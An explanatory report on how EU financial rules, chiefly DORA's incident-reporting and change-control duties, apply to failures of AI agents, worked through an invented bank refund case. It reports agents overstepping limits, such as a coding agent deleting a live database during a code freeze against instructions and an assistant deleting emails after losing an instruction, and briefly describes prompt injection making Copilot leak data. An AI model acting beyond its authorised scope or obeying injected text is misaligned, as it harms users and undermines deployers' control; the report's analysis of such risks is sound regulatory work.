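# Regulating AI agent failures through existing rules or AI-specific law

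## What an AI agent failure is and which rules could cover it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out, for example by sending payments or editing files, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents in customer service, recruitment, software development and finance. Agents sometimes fail by paying the wrong people, deleting data or entering systems they should have left alone.

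Regulators can respond to such a failure in two ways. On the existing-rules route, they treat it as something the law already covers, such as a technology incident, a failed change to a computer system, a supplier's failure or a defective product. On the AI-specific route, they apply law written for AI, chiefly the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). The choice affects who must report the failure, who must fix it, who pays and how long all of that takes. Finance is a good place to compare the two routes because banks already work under detailed technology rules and answer to supervisors who can question them at any time.

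### What makes a system an agent

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) defines agents by what they do. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks and decides their order. It calls outside software, such as a database, web browser or payment gateway, and takes the intermediate steps without asking for approval each time. It changes something outside itself, for instance by sending an email or executing a transaction. It then checks the result and adjusts by retrying, changing its approach or passing the matter to a person.

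For a regulator, what an agent changes in the outside world matters most. A language model might draft a letter about a refund for an employee to send or discard, whereas an agent reads the complaint, looks up the payment, accepts the claim and sends the money. The AI Act does not define "agent", but its broad definition of an AI system covers agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field in which it works, the outside actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design matters much less, since most agents are built the same way, as a language model that can call tools.

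An agent usually involves two companies. The model developer trained the AI model the agent runs on, and the AI Act calls this company a provider. The deployer, for example a bank, uses the agent in its own business. The Act regulates the model and the agent separately, so a bank that builds its own agent on another company's model can be both the agent's provider and its deployer.

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" only for several coordinated agents that work on complex goals over long periods, but many regulators also use it for single agents.

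### Four kinds of failure

The same wrong payment can have different causes, and the law often treats those causes differently, so it helps to separate failures by cause. "Permission" below means whatever the deployer has authorised, whether a technical lock or only an instruction enforces the limit.

An agent can take a wrong action within its permissions. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude run a small office vending machine. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Agents* that Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Setting prices was its job, so access controls would not have stopped those sales. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

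An AI agent can also act beyond its permissions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) includes a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody may alter the live system, and after repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent evidently had the technical access to delete the database and was restricted only by its instructions. An agent can also lose instructions from its working memory. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of agent incidents, describes an assistant whose user had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. The assistant lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation, and it deleted more than 200 emails.

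An agent's behaviour can change without any action by the deployer, because the model developer can replace or adjust the underlying model. In *The FCA’s long term review into AI and retail financial services*, a speech from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) asked what reasonable steps a bank manager can take when the underlying model updates weekly and contains parts the bank does not control. Mills's review reported in July 2026 and, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026), pointed to a shift from checking a model once, at deployment, to monitoring it while it runs.

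Finally, an outsider can manipulate the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious. *The Agent Incident Registry* classes this as a demonstrated capability rather than realised harm, because nobody has documented harm to a customer.

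The agent failures recorded in real use differ from those in demonstrated attacks. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks were prompt injections. Only 2 of the 72 incidents in real use were prompt injections, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm in real use, with 32 cases, compared with 10 of data disclosure. Across the whole catalogue, 27 incidents came from agents that went beyond their scope and 25 from agents that acted on the wrong file, recipient, amount or environment.

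A rule that applied only to attacks would therefore miss most of the recorded harm. The numbers are incomplete, though, because a public catalogue includes only failures that became public. Its well-known cases come from coding tools and personal assistants, and it will not include a bank that quietly reverses a bad batch of payments. Failures after an update are probably the hardest to spot from outside, because a customer who sees a wrong payment cannot know that the model changed the night before.

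### The refund case

The following case is invented, and every figure in it is fictional. It gives each set of rules the same facts to work on.

A bank uses an agent to settle disputes for 90,000 users. The bank built the agent on a model that it rents from a developer. At 02:00 on a Monday the developer updates the model, and the agent starts paying some refunds twice, refusing others that are valid, and deleting documents that customers had uploaded. The bank notices at 08:00 on Tuesday.

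| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Users of the service | 90,000 |
| Time from the update to discovery | 30 hours |
| Customers affected | 12,000 |
| Money the agent wrongly paid out | €1.9 million |
| Money the agent wrongly refused | €0.4 million |
| Customers who lost uploaded documents | 800 |

The failure affects about 13% of the service's users. If the wrong payments were made at a steady rate, they cost about €63,000 an hour, and a check at 08:00 on Monday would have limited the loss to about €380,000. The bank initially bears the €1.9 million loss, though it may try to recover the money from customers who did nothing wrong. Customers bear the €0.4 million loss, which is money they should have received. The lost documents may have no obvious price.

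The case involves more than one kind of failure. An update triggered it, and no outsider took part. The double payments and the refusals were wrong decisions of a kind the agent was authorised to make. Whether the deletions exceeded its permissions depends on what the bank had authorised it to do with customers' files.

This scenario is plausible. Nannini and colleagues list processing refunds among the ordinary actions of customer service agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, notes that agents already carry out transactions with stored payment credentials. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (December 2025) reported that British banks led their European rivals in trying out agents on customer-facing tasks, and that NatWest was testing the technology to investigate and analyse complaints. The invented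 bank goes one step further by letting its agent make payments.

### How rules differ in subject, timing and force

A technology-neutral rule applies to an activity or a result. The FCA's Consumer Duty, for instance, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to their customers, whether the harm comes from a clerk, a spreadsheet or an agent. An AI-specific rule applies because the system is AI. The AI Act sorts AI systems by intended use and sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, those intended for uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as credit scoring or recruitment.

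Guidance can blur the line between existing rules and AI-specific law, because a regulator may publish a document about AI that only explains how general duties apply to it. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for AI but told them not to treat AI as a separate risk category. A bank that fell short would still answer for ordinary control failures.

Rules also differ in when they apply. Some apply before harm and require a company to test a system, assess its risks, limit what it may do or obtain approval. In the refund case, such a rule would concern what the bank or the developer did before the new version of the model reached customers. Others apply after harm and require the company to report the event, restore the data, or repay or compensate people. The AI Act mainly imposes duties before harm, using a system of assessment that its drafters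 borrowed from product safety law. Liability law applies almost entirely after harm, although the prospect of paying can make companies more careful beforehand.

Regulators also apply rules through supervision, the continuing questioning and correction of firms, and enforcement, a formal finding of breach with a sanction. After the refund case, a supervisor could ask for the agent's logs, insist that the bank cap automatic payments and check a month later that it had, all without finding that the bank broke any rule. Enforcement takes an investigation, evidence that will survive a challenge and a decision, often a public one. Supervision usually happens in private, which makes it hard to compare how well two sets of rules work. A count of fines understates what regulators do, and outsiders have little means of checking a regulator's assurance that supervision is working. Neither supervision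 nor enforcement necessarily gets money to the customer, who may have to complain to the bank or go to court.

### Two positions on the existing duties

Regulators who rely on existing rules see AI agents as a new cause of familiar failures, which existing duties already cover. A bank must treat customers properly, control changes to its systems and manage its suppliers, whether a person or an agent made the mistake. The FCA plans no extra rules for AI because it thinks flexible principles best suit a fast-moving technology. In the FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that "legislation will never keep up." In November 2026 the FCA followed this with *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out its expectations for firms and technology companies. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises them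 as keeping the regulated firm and its senior managers responsible whether they built the system or bought it. The OCC ranks risk by consequences and delegated authority, so a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents.

Others reply that these duties were designed for stable systems, regulated firms and human decisions. According to Mills, regulators built their frameworks for systems that changed occasionally and models that behaved predictably, with responsibility held inside the firm. Now models change continuously, harm can spread within hours, and developers, data suppliers and hosting companies share responsibility with the bank. Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as Acting Comptroller until February 2025, warned in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) of a "category error". Banks have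 one set of controls for models, another for software and a third for bought-in services. An agent resembles all three, so a bank that applies one set ignores the risks the others cover, and a bank that applies all three may still miss risks that are new. Gardhouse and colleagues add that regulation has tended to assume that an AI system affects the world through a person who uses it, whereas an agent acts without one.

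The second argument does not automatically favour AI-specific law. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act itself, which they say tacitly assumes that a system has clear limits at deployment and a fairly stable level of risk afterwards. Mills kept to the FCA's technology-neutral approach and asked how to apply it. So the dispute is partly about how far general duties can cover AI agents. In the foreword to the DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), Mark Steward, chief executive of Dubai's financial regulator, similarly asks whether the changes are material enough to call for different assumptions, or for adapting how firms apply and test their existing frameworks. The refund case makes this easier to check, because for each duty we can ask whether anybody held it at 02:00 on Monday and whether they could have met it before 08:00 on Tuesday.

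### The categories to test

Several legal categories could cover the refund case, each based on a different part of the facts. One comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, which has governed technology risk in finance since 17 January 2025.

| Possible category | Fact that points to it |
|---|---|
| Technology incident under DORA | A banking service gave wrong results for 30 hours |
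| Failed change, or failed validation of a model | The model changed and the bank did not notice until the next day |
| Breach of customer protection duties, for which a named manager may answer | The agent refused valid refunds worth €0.4 million |
| Failure of an outsourced service | The bank rents the model, and the developer changed it |
| Defective product | 800 customers lost documents |
| High-risk AI system under the AI Act | An AI system decided what customers received |
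| Incident at a model developer | The trouble began with the developer's update |

Some of these categories may not fit, and several may apply at once, with different authorities in charge. They also take effect at different speeds. Mills's remark that harm can now scale "in hours, not months" fits the refund case, where the money had gone before anyone at the bank knew there was a problem. How soon after 08:00 on Tuesday would each route lead to a report to an authority, a sanction against whoever was at fault, and payment of €0.4 million to the customers the agent refused? Would the burden fall on the bank, which financial supervisors already know, or on the developer that changed the model?

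## Reporting an agent failure as a technology incident under DORA

Under DORA, a bank must notify its supervisor within hours of a major incident, and it fills in the same form whether the cause was a failed server, a thief or an AI agent. The bank has to report an agent's mistake even if the agent's developer caused it, but only if the mistake fits definitions that the EU adopted in 2022 for financial technology in general.

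### Why an agent falls under DORA

DORA governs information and communication technology (ICT) and defines an ICT asset as software or hardware in the network and information systems that a financial firm uses. An agent that a bank uses is software, so it counts as an ICT asset even if the bank rents the underlying model. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, takes the same view in its 2025 guidance on ICT risks from AI in financial firms, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*. The guidance classifies an AI system as a kind of network and information system, and the model inside it as an ICT asset.

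That brings the agent within the bank's risk controls, but its failure must also meet the definition of an "ICT-related incident". Article 3 defines such incidents as events that the bank did not plan, that compromise the security of its network and information systems, and that harm its data or services. The developer planned the 02:00 update, but the bank did not. Losing customers' documents harms data, and paying some refunds twice while refusing others harms a service.

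The condition about security is harder to apply. DORA takes its definition of security from Directive 2022/2555, the EU's general cybersecurity law, which defines it as a system's ability to resist any event that may compromise data or services. An incident can therefore occur without an attacker. The bank could still object that nothing compromised its systems, because the agent received claims, decided them and carried out its decisions while every server kept running.

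Banks are also covered by a second definition that avoids most of this difficulty. An "operational or security payment-related incident" is an unplanned event that harms payment data or payment services, "whether ICT-related or not". The definition does not require a security failure. Article 23 applies DORA's reporting rules to these events at banks, payment institutions, electronic money institutions and account information service providers. An agent that pays refunds twice harms a payment service on any ordinary reading, so the bank would not have to settle whether a bad decision by working software is a security failure.

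### The risk framework and the board

Articles 5 to 16 set out what a financial firm must do before anything fails. The management body, which at a bank usually means the board, is ultimately responsible for ICT risk. It must approve the framework for managing that risk, decide how much risk the firm will tolerate, provide the budget and keep its own knowledge up to date. The firm must review the framework every year and after a major incident. Article 16 sets shorter requirements for some small firms.

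Several of these duties bear directly on the refund case.

| Article | Duty | What a supervisor could ask the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Keep an inventory of ICT assets and of processes that depend on suppliers | Had the bank recorded that refunds depended on the developer's model? |
| 9 | Limit access to what approved tasks require | Did the agent need the power to delete customers' documents? |
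| 10 | Detect anomalies promptly, with alert thresholds | Why did no alert reach staff for 30 hours? |
| 11 | Contain the damage and estimate the losses | Could staff stop the agent and handle refunds another way? |
| 12 | Back up data and test its restoration | Could the bank recover the documents of 800 customers? |

Article 9 also requires change control, which the next section covers.

Most of these questions can be answered without knowing how a language model works. An alert for two payments on one claim would have caught the double refunds, and a bank could have built one decades ago. Wrong refusals are harder to detect, because they look like any other refusal until somebody checks them. A sudden rise in the refusal rate would show up only if someone had set an alert for it. BaFin suggests monitoring AI systems in real time for unexpected patterns of decisions and logging their relevant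 output for later analysis.

The framework covers more than incidents. Article 3 defines ICT risk broadly, as any reasonably identifiable circumstance in the use of network and information systems that could compromise, among other things, a firm's operations or the services it provides. A bank that persuaded its supervisor that the agent's wrong decisions were not an ICT incident would still have to explain how it had managed the risk of them. However, the duties are general. For example, Article 10 requires a bank to detect anomalies "promptly" but does not set a time limit in hours.

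### From detection to classification

When the bank notices the problem at 08:00 on Tuesday, Article 17 requires it to follow a set process in which staff log the incident, assign it a severity, contain it and look for the root cause. If the incident is major, they must also report it to senior management and tell the board about its impact and the extra controls needed. The bank must record every ICT-related incident, but it must report only major ones to its supervisor.

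Article 18 lists the criteria for classifying an incident, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of the thresholds in the table below. An incident at a critical service is also major if it involves malicious, unauthorised access to the firm's systems that may lead to data loss, even if it crosses no other threshold.

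The bank must therefore decide first whether the agent's failure affected a critical service. Critical services include any financial service that requires authorisation or that a financial authority supervises, as well as systems that support the firm's critical or important functions. Even if settling disputes is only complaint handling, the agent also sent the money, and making payments for customers is a service that requires authorisation. Refunding customers may also be a critical or important function, because the bank may owe some of these refunds under payments law, and DORA includes any function that would materially impair the firm's compliance with financial services law if performed badly. The failure very probably affected a critical service.

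An agent that a bank uses only internally, for instance to sort job applications or clean up a test database, might not affect a critical service. The bank would then not have to report the agent's failure under DORA, however serious it was.

| Criterion | Main thresholds | Refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of its average daily transactions by number or value | Crossed: 12,000 of 90,000 users, or 13.3% |
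| Duration and downtime | Longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime of ICT services that support critical or important functions | Crossed: at least 30 hours |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses to the firm above €100,000 | Crossed on the ordinary reading: €1.9 million |
| Data losses | Harm to data that impairs the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements, or malicious access that may cause data loss | Probably crossed: 800 customers lost documents |
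| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a material loss of clients | Probably crossed |
| Geographical spread | Impact in at least two EU Member States | Depends on where the customers are |

The number of clients and the duration are enough to make the incident major. The bank measures duration from when the incident began until staff resolve it, using its logs to find the start if it discovers the problem late. It cannot count from 08:00 on Tuesday, when staff first looked.

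To apply the economic threshold, the firm must add up the costs the Commission lists, including stolen funds, staff time, legal advice and customer compensation, without deducting money it recovers. Refunds that an agent pays twice to the bank's own customers do not exactly match any listed item. The bank would still find it hard to defend leaving out €1.9 million on that ground, and contacting 12,000 people and correcting their accounts might cost more than the €100,000 threshold anyway.

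The order in which the failure crossed the thresholds also matters. If the errors came at a steady rate, losses passed €100,000 at about 03:35 on Monday. The number of affected customers passed 9,000, or 10% of users, at about 00:30 on Tuesday, and the duration passed 24 hours at 02:00. The failure therefore became a major incident about seven and a half hours before anybody at the bank knew of it. If staff had caught and fixed it at 08:00 on Monday, it would have affected only about 2,400 customers and clearly crossed only the economic threshold. The bank might then have had nothing to report, unless the wrong refunds made up more than 10% of the service's average daily transactions, or the lost documents or customers' complaints crossed another threshold.

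The rule for malicious access mainly helps with attacks. If an outsider used prompt injection to make the refund agent reveal customers' files, the bank could probably treat that as malicious access and would not need to count customers or hours. But most of the real-use failures in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* involved no attacker, so failures like them would have to meet the numerical thresholds to qualify.

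### The deadlines after 14:00 on Tuesday

Suppose the bank classifies the incident as major at 14:00 on Tuesday, six hours after noticing it. The time limits come from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025).

| Report | Time limit | Refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | 4 hours after classification, and no later than 24 hours after the bank became aware of the incident | Tuesday, 18:00 |
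| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the bank submitted the initial notification | Friday, 18:00, or earlier if the bank notified early |
| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report | About a month after that Friday, or later if the bank files an update |

The four-hour limit applies because the 24-hour limit would not run out until 08:00 on Wednesday. The supervisor would hear of the failure by 18:00 on Tuesday, 40 hours after the update and 10 hours after the bank noticed. Weekends and bank holidays do not extend the first two deadlines for banks, but if the final report falls due on one of those days, the bank has until noon on the next working day.

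In a short initial notification, the bank describes the incident, explains how it discovered it, lists the criteria that made it major and gives the origin if known. The intermediate report covers the business processes affected, the impact on customers' financial interests and any temporary fixes. The bank must update this report once normal service returns. The final report sets out the root causes, the resolution, the costs and any money recovered.

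A month may not be long enough to find the root cause of an agent's failure. The bank's logs would show that the agent's decisions changed after 02:00 on Monday, but only the developer could explain what had changed in the model. The bank might know only the version number. Whether it could demand an explanation depends on its contract and on DORA's rules for suppliers, covered later.

The bank also has some control over when its initial notification is due. If it has not classified the incident as major within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, the notification is due four hours after it does. A bank that spent three days deciding whether a series of odd refunds was an incident could still meet that deadline. Its supervisor could criticise the delay under Article 17, which requires a working classification process, but the criticism would be about the quality of that process, not a missed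 deadline. Agent failures make this kind of delay more likely, because staff may need days of checking claims to establish that refunds are wrong, whereas they can tell within minutes that a website is down.

When a major incident affects customers' financial interests, Article 19 also requires the bank to tell them without undue delay about the incident and the steps it has taken to limit the harm. The customers the agent refused would then learn that something had gone wrong, but nothing in Articles 17 to 19 requires the bank to pay them the €0.4 million.

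The supervisor must acknowledge each report and may offer feedback, but the bank remains fully responsible for handling the incident. The national authority passes the details to the relevant European authority and, for banks, to the European Central Bank (ECB). If the incident matters in other countries, the European authority notifies supervisors there. If the same model update broke refund agents at six banks in four countries, DORA would give supervisors a way to notice the pattern, provided that the reports showed the common cause.

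### What the 2025 incident figures can show

The first annual figures suggest that the reports would not reliably do so. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents, or about 282 a month, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the EU's authorities for banking, securities and insurance. Banks accounted for more than 60% of the incidents and payment firms for another 16%.

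For each incident, firms choose one or more of five root causes.

| Root cause | Share of major incidents |
|---|---|
| System failure or malfunction | Half |
| External event | 32% |
| Process failure | 19% |
| Human error | 12% |
| Malicious action | No overall share given |

The shares overlap because firms can select several causes. There is no category for AI, and the refund case could reasonably go under three of the existing ones. The agent malfunctioned, which is a system failure. The bank did not notice for 30 hours, which is a process failure. The problem began with a supplier's update, and firms can record a supplier's failure as an external event. A bank could truthfully select all three without revealing that an AI agent was involved.

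The individual report may contain more detail. The template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) includes a field for root causes, alongside the classification fields, where a bank could tell its supervisor that an agent was involved. But the ESAs' published figures use the broad categories, so nobody outside the authorities can tell how many of the 3,383 incidents agents caused, if any. BaFin recommends that firms label incidents connected with AI systems in their own records. If all firms did so and the template had a field for that label, supervisors could count agent failures without a new law or a new reporting duty. This looks like the easiest improvement to make under the existing rules.

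Failures at third parties, such as technology suppliers or other financial firms, caused 29% of major incidents. An incident that began with a model developer's update would therefore be unusual only in the kind of supplier involved.

Most incidents did limited damage. Almost 60% affected no clients or fewer than 1,000, while the refund case affected 12,000. The cost figures are weak. Firms reported zero costs for almost 40% of incidents and costs below €1,000 for another 10% or so, and they left the field empty for a further 15%. The ESAs suspect that many of the zeros are mistakes, because firms should count staff time spent on an incident. Some firms entered dates where the form required amounts of money recovered. The ESAs also left out about 15% of the incidents that firms notified in 2025, because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026.

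The ESAs classed 18% of major incidents as payment-related but think firms may be under-reporting this type, perhaps because they do not tick every option that applies. This matters for agents because "payment-related" is the type that best fits an agent paying the wrong people. If firms leave that box empty after ordinary failures, they may well do the same when the payment system worked and only the decision to pay was wrong.

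### BaFin's guidance and the July 2026 letters

BaFin published its guidance on 18 December 2025 to help banks and insurers apply DORA to AI. It is not binding, and BaFin states that it sets no supervisory expectations. It mainly advises firms to treat AI systems like their other ICT assets, with stricter controls for AI that supports critical functions than for an assistant that people fully supervise. It recommends reviewing access rights, testing for attacks and agreeing with cloud providers how they will report incidents in AI systems. It also suggests controlling model versions so that a firm can return to an earlier one after a malfunction. This could have helped the refund bank at 08:00 on Tuesday, but a firm that rents a model can return to an old version only if the developer still offers it.

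BaFin's guidance takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act but deliberately leaves out autonomy, the feature that makes an agent different from other software. It also leaves out adaptiveness and the development and validation of the mathematical model. Its detailed case study covers an assistant that helps employees write texts, emails and presentations, and that doesn't pay customers or delete files without an employee's involvement.

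BaFin also describes hallucinations, meaning convincing but false statements by a model, as a challenge that is not directly relevant to ICT. That may be sensible for an assistant whose user reads the draft, but an agent can make a payment based on the same kind of error. Suppose the refund agent invented a rule that customers must claim within ten days and rejected everyone who claimed later. Following BaFin's remark, the bank might treat this as poor model quality, outside DORA. But the guidance also advises firms to detect ICT incidents that arise from AI systems so that they can act at once on model errors, data loss or performance problems. BaFin does not explain where an ordinary model error ends and an ICT incident begins.

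The most prominent European statements on AI and financial technology in 2026 were about AI-enabled cyberattacks rather than agent failures. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote on 7 July to the chief executives of the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) warned that new AI models can find software vulnerabilities and write working attacks at unprecedented speed. The ECB asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October 2026 covering faster repair of vulnerabilities, better monitoring and detection, and checks on suppliers, with named responsibilities and timetables. To free staff for the work, the ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027.

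Three weeks later the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) published a joint statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). The ESAs considered DORA and the AI Act a solid foundation for dealing with highly capable models and gave examples of precautions without adding requirements. Almost all of the statement concerns attackers who use AI. Each document refers only briefly to risks from a bank's own use of such models, in a passage about updating the bank's limits on risk.

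Some of the advice would help with agents anyway. The ESAs recommend inventories that include AI components, minimal access rights, and plans for reversing a faulty update. But Buch also asked banks to prepare for more frequent patches in larger volumes, and the ESAs encouraged them to investigate automated patching for high-risk systems. Both attached conditions, such as sufficient testing and stable operations. Even so, a bank that shortens its checks to keep attackers out will have less time to spot a change in how its agent behaves. The refund case began with an update that reached customers before anyone at the bank had tested it.

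### When the agent is wrong and every system works

The refund case is easy to classify under DORA because it is large. In a smaller case, an agent could send 500 refunds of €150 to the wrong people within an hour before staff stop it. This would affect 0.6% of the service's users and pay out €75,000, with no server failure or data loss. If the service normally handles at least 5,000 transactions a day, the event would cross none of the numerical thresholds, and the bank would not have to report it unless it attracted complaints or press coverage.

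That result is defensible, since supervisors set thresholds to avoid receiving reports of small events. A slower failure is more troubling. Suppose the update had only made the refund agent reject valid claims. Over three weeks, it turns away 4,000 customers who are each owed €100. They make up 4.4% of users, below the 10% threshold. The service has no downtime, because the agent answers every claim immediately. The failure easily exceeds the 24-hour threshold, but meeting one threshold is not enough to make it reportable.

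The customers have lost €0.4 million, but the economic threshold counts only costs and losses to the financial firm. The bank has kept money it should have paid out, so it may have no loss to count until it starts paying compensation or spending heavily on corrections. An agent that wrongly withholds money may therefore take weeks to cross the economic threshold, which an agent that wrongly gives money away crosses within hours. The failure might still cross the transaction threshold if the bank treats a refused refund as an affected transaction and compares the total from three weeks of refusals with a daily average. The Commission's regulation does not settle either point.

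The best reply on behalf of DORA is that the reputation threshold would catch this case. Despite its name, the threshold can be met without publicity, either through repeated complaints from different clients or because the incident is likely to make the firm fail to meet regulatory requirements. Some of the 4,000 customers would surely complain, and if the law entitled them to their refunds, the bank would also be in breach. Either fact, together with the duration, would make the incident major. Firms do use this criterion, since about 16% of the major incidents in 2025 met it.

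DORA also requires a firm to treat repeated incidents as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice within six months and together meet the criteria. Most firms must check for such patterns every month. A refund agent's mistakes could become reportable this way if it made the same one repeatedly in small batches. Even when incidents are not major, the bank must record those related to ICT and look for their causes, and its supervisor can ask to see the framework at any time.

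This reply largely succeeds for payments. The remaining problem is mostly detection, because a threshold based on complaints works only when customers realise that the agent was wrong. Someone who receives a polite and plausible refusal may accept it. An AI-specific reporting duty would have the same weakness, since a bank cannot report an error it has not found. To find such errors, the bank would have to check a sample of refusals by hand or compare the agent's refusal rate before and after each update.

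The reply is weaker for decisions that do not involve payment services. BaFin notes that insurers already use AI to support claims handlers, for example to pay small claims automatically. If an insurer's agent began rejecting valid claims, the wider definition of payment-related incidents would not apply, because it covers only banks and certain payment firms. To treat the failure as an incident, the insurer would have to accept that a wrong decision by working software had compromised the security of its systems. Its lawyers could cite BaFin's remark on hallucinations to argue that it had not, and the insurer might then have nothing to report under DORA even after thousands of customers had complained.

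## Change control and model validation in banks

DORA's reporting duties begin once a bank has noticed a failure, but its rules on change control apply earlier, when somebody alters a live system. In the refund case, that happened at 02:00 on Monday. Under change control, a firm assesses, tests and approves each change and makes sure it can undo the change. Banks also validate and monitor the models they rely on, which is called model risk management. US supervisors wrote influential guidance on this practice in 2011, then replaced it in April 2026 with a version that leaves out AI agents.

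### The steps DORA requires

Article 9 of DORA requires financial firms to record, assess, test and approve every change to their ICT systems, including changes to software, hardware, firmware and security parameters. They must carry out each change in a controlled way and verify the result. They must also have written policies for patches and updates. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the steps, mainly in Article 17.

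Suppose the bank wants to let its refund agent settle claims of up to €500 without an employee's approval, up from €200.

| Step | What the firm must do | The higher refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Describe the purpose, scope, timetable and expected outcome | Pay claims between €200 and €500 faster, starting on a set date |
| Risk assessment | Work out how the change affects security measures and whether it needs more of them | Anyone who manipulates the agent can now take more per claim |
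| Test | Test the change in a controlled way, with quality assurance | Run old claims through the agent and compare its decisions with the correct ones |
| Approval | Keep the people who approve a change independent of those who request it or carry it out | The complaints department asks, and someone outside it and the technical team decides |
| Fall-back | Set out how to abort the change or recover from it, and who does so | Restore the €200 limit, and name a person who can do that at night |

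A firm can make an emergency change faster, but it must still have safeguards, and it must document, reassess and approve the change afterwards.

An agent is harder to test than ordinary software. A conventional refund program gives the same answer to the same claim every time, so a tester can check each rule once. A language model may answer the same claim differently on different runs, so the bank has to test many claims and decide what error rate it will accept. If the agent makes no mistakes on 300 test claims, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent that handles 3,000 claims a day could then make up to about 30 wrong decisions daily.

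### Which events change an agent

The change rules depend on people knowing when a system has changed, and with an agent they may not know. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post about the new US guidance, lists four reasons an agent's behaviour can shift: an update to the underlying model, an edit to the instructions around it, a different set of tools, or a type of input that nobody has validated it on. There are other causes, and DORA treats them unequally.

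| Event | Who causes it | Does DORA's change control apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt, meaning the agent's standing instructions | The bank | Yes, because the prompt works as part of the software |
| New tool, such as access to a document store | The bank | Yes, because it changes the system |
| New permission, such as the power to delete files | The bank | Yes, because it changes a security parameter |
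| Edit to a policy document that the agent consults | The bank, often staff outside IT | Probably, though the person editing may see it as ordinary paperwork |
| Model update | The developer | On the wording, yes, but the bank may not know about it |
| Loss or alteration of the agent's memory | The agent | Unclear |
| New kinds of claim, or new tricks by fraudsters | Customers or criminals | No, because nobody has altered the system |

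A new prompt is harder to recognise as a change than a new tool or permission, because anyone can write one in ordinary English. A manager who adds "be generous with long-standing customers" to the agent's instructions may not think of it as changing software, but it could affect thousands of payments. The bank can keep prompts in the same controlled store as its program code, so that nobody can alter one without a record and an approval. It would have to do the same for the policy documents.

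Change control is harder to apply to an agent's memory. The assistant that lost an instruction and deleted its user's emails had the same model, tools and permissions as before. A bank can't approve every change to an agent's memory in advance, but it can test the memory mechanism as part of the system and keep important limits outside the memory, for example by not giving the agent permission to delete anything.

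The developer's update causes the most serious difficulty. Article 9 covers all changes to ICT systems, including those a supplier makes. It would be a weak defence for a bank to say that it could not test a change it had not heard about, because DORA keeps a firm fully responsible for compliance when it uses suppliers. A supervisor would probably ask why the bank had agreed to rent a model that could change without warning.

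Banks can often avoid automatic model updates, because developers commonly sell access to a fixed, dated version of a model as well as the latest one. A bank that chooses a fixed version decides for itself when to move to the next, so every step in Article 17 can apply. Contracts can also require developers to announce updates (see the section on outsourcing). But developers eventually retire fixed versions, and the same version can behave differently if the computers running it change. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had intermittently worsened Claude's answers during August and early September, although it had not intended to change the models.

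Change control does not apply when customers or criminals change their behaviour, because the bank has no change to request or approve. The bank would have to notice that performance had got worse. DORA's duty to detect anomalies partly covers this, and model risk management covers it more directly. The AI Act has a separate trigger, "substantial modification", for changes to high-risk systems.

### The refund case under the change rules

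At 02:00 on Monday the bank had no request, test, approval or fall-back plan for the change that reached its customers. Whether it broke Article 9 depends on its earlier decision to deploy the agent. If the bank had rented the model on terms that always gave it the latest version, it had accepted unannounced changes, and the supervisor would want to see the risk assessment behind that choice. If it had paid for a fixed version and the developer changed it anyway, the bank would have a much stronger case on testing and approval, and could blame the developer.

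The bank would still have to explain why it took 30 hours to notice the problem. A bank can check an agent continually by testing it on old claims with known answers. If such a check had run at 03:00 on Monday and could stop the agent automatically, it would have limited the wrong payments to about €63,000 and the affected customers to about 400, assuming a steady error rate. The check needs no cooperation from the developer and works whether or not anyone has announced an update.

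If the bank had stayed on a fixed version, it could also have introduced the new one gradually. Had it sent only 1% of claims to the new version, the same 30 hours of undetected errors would have affected about 120 customers and cost about €19,000.

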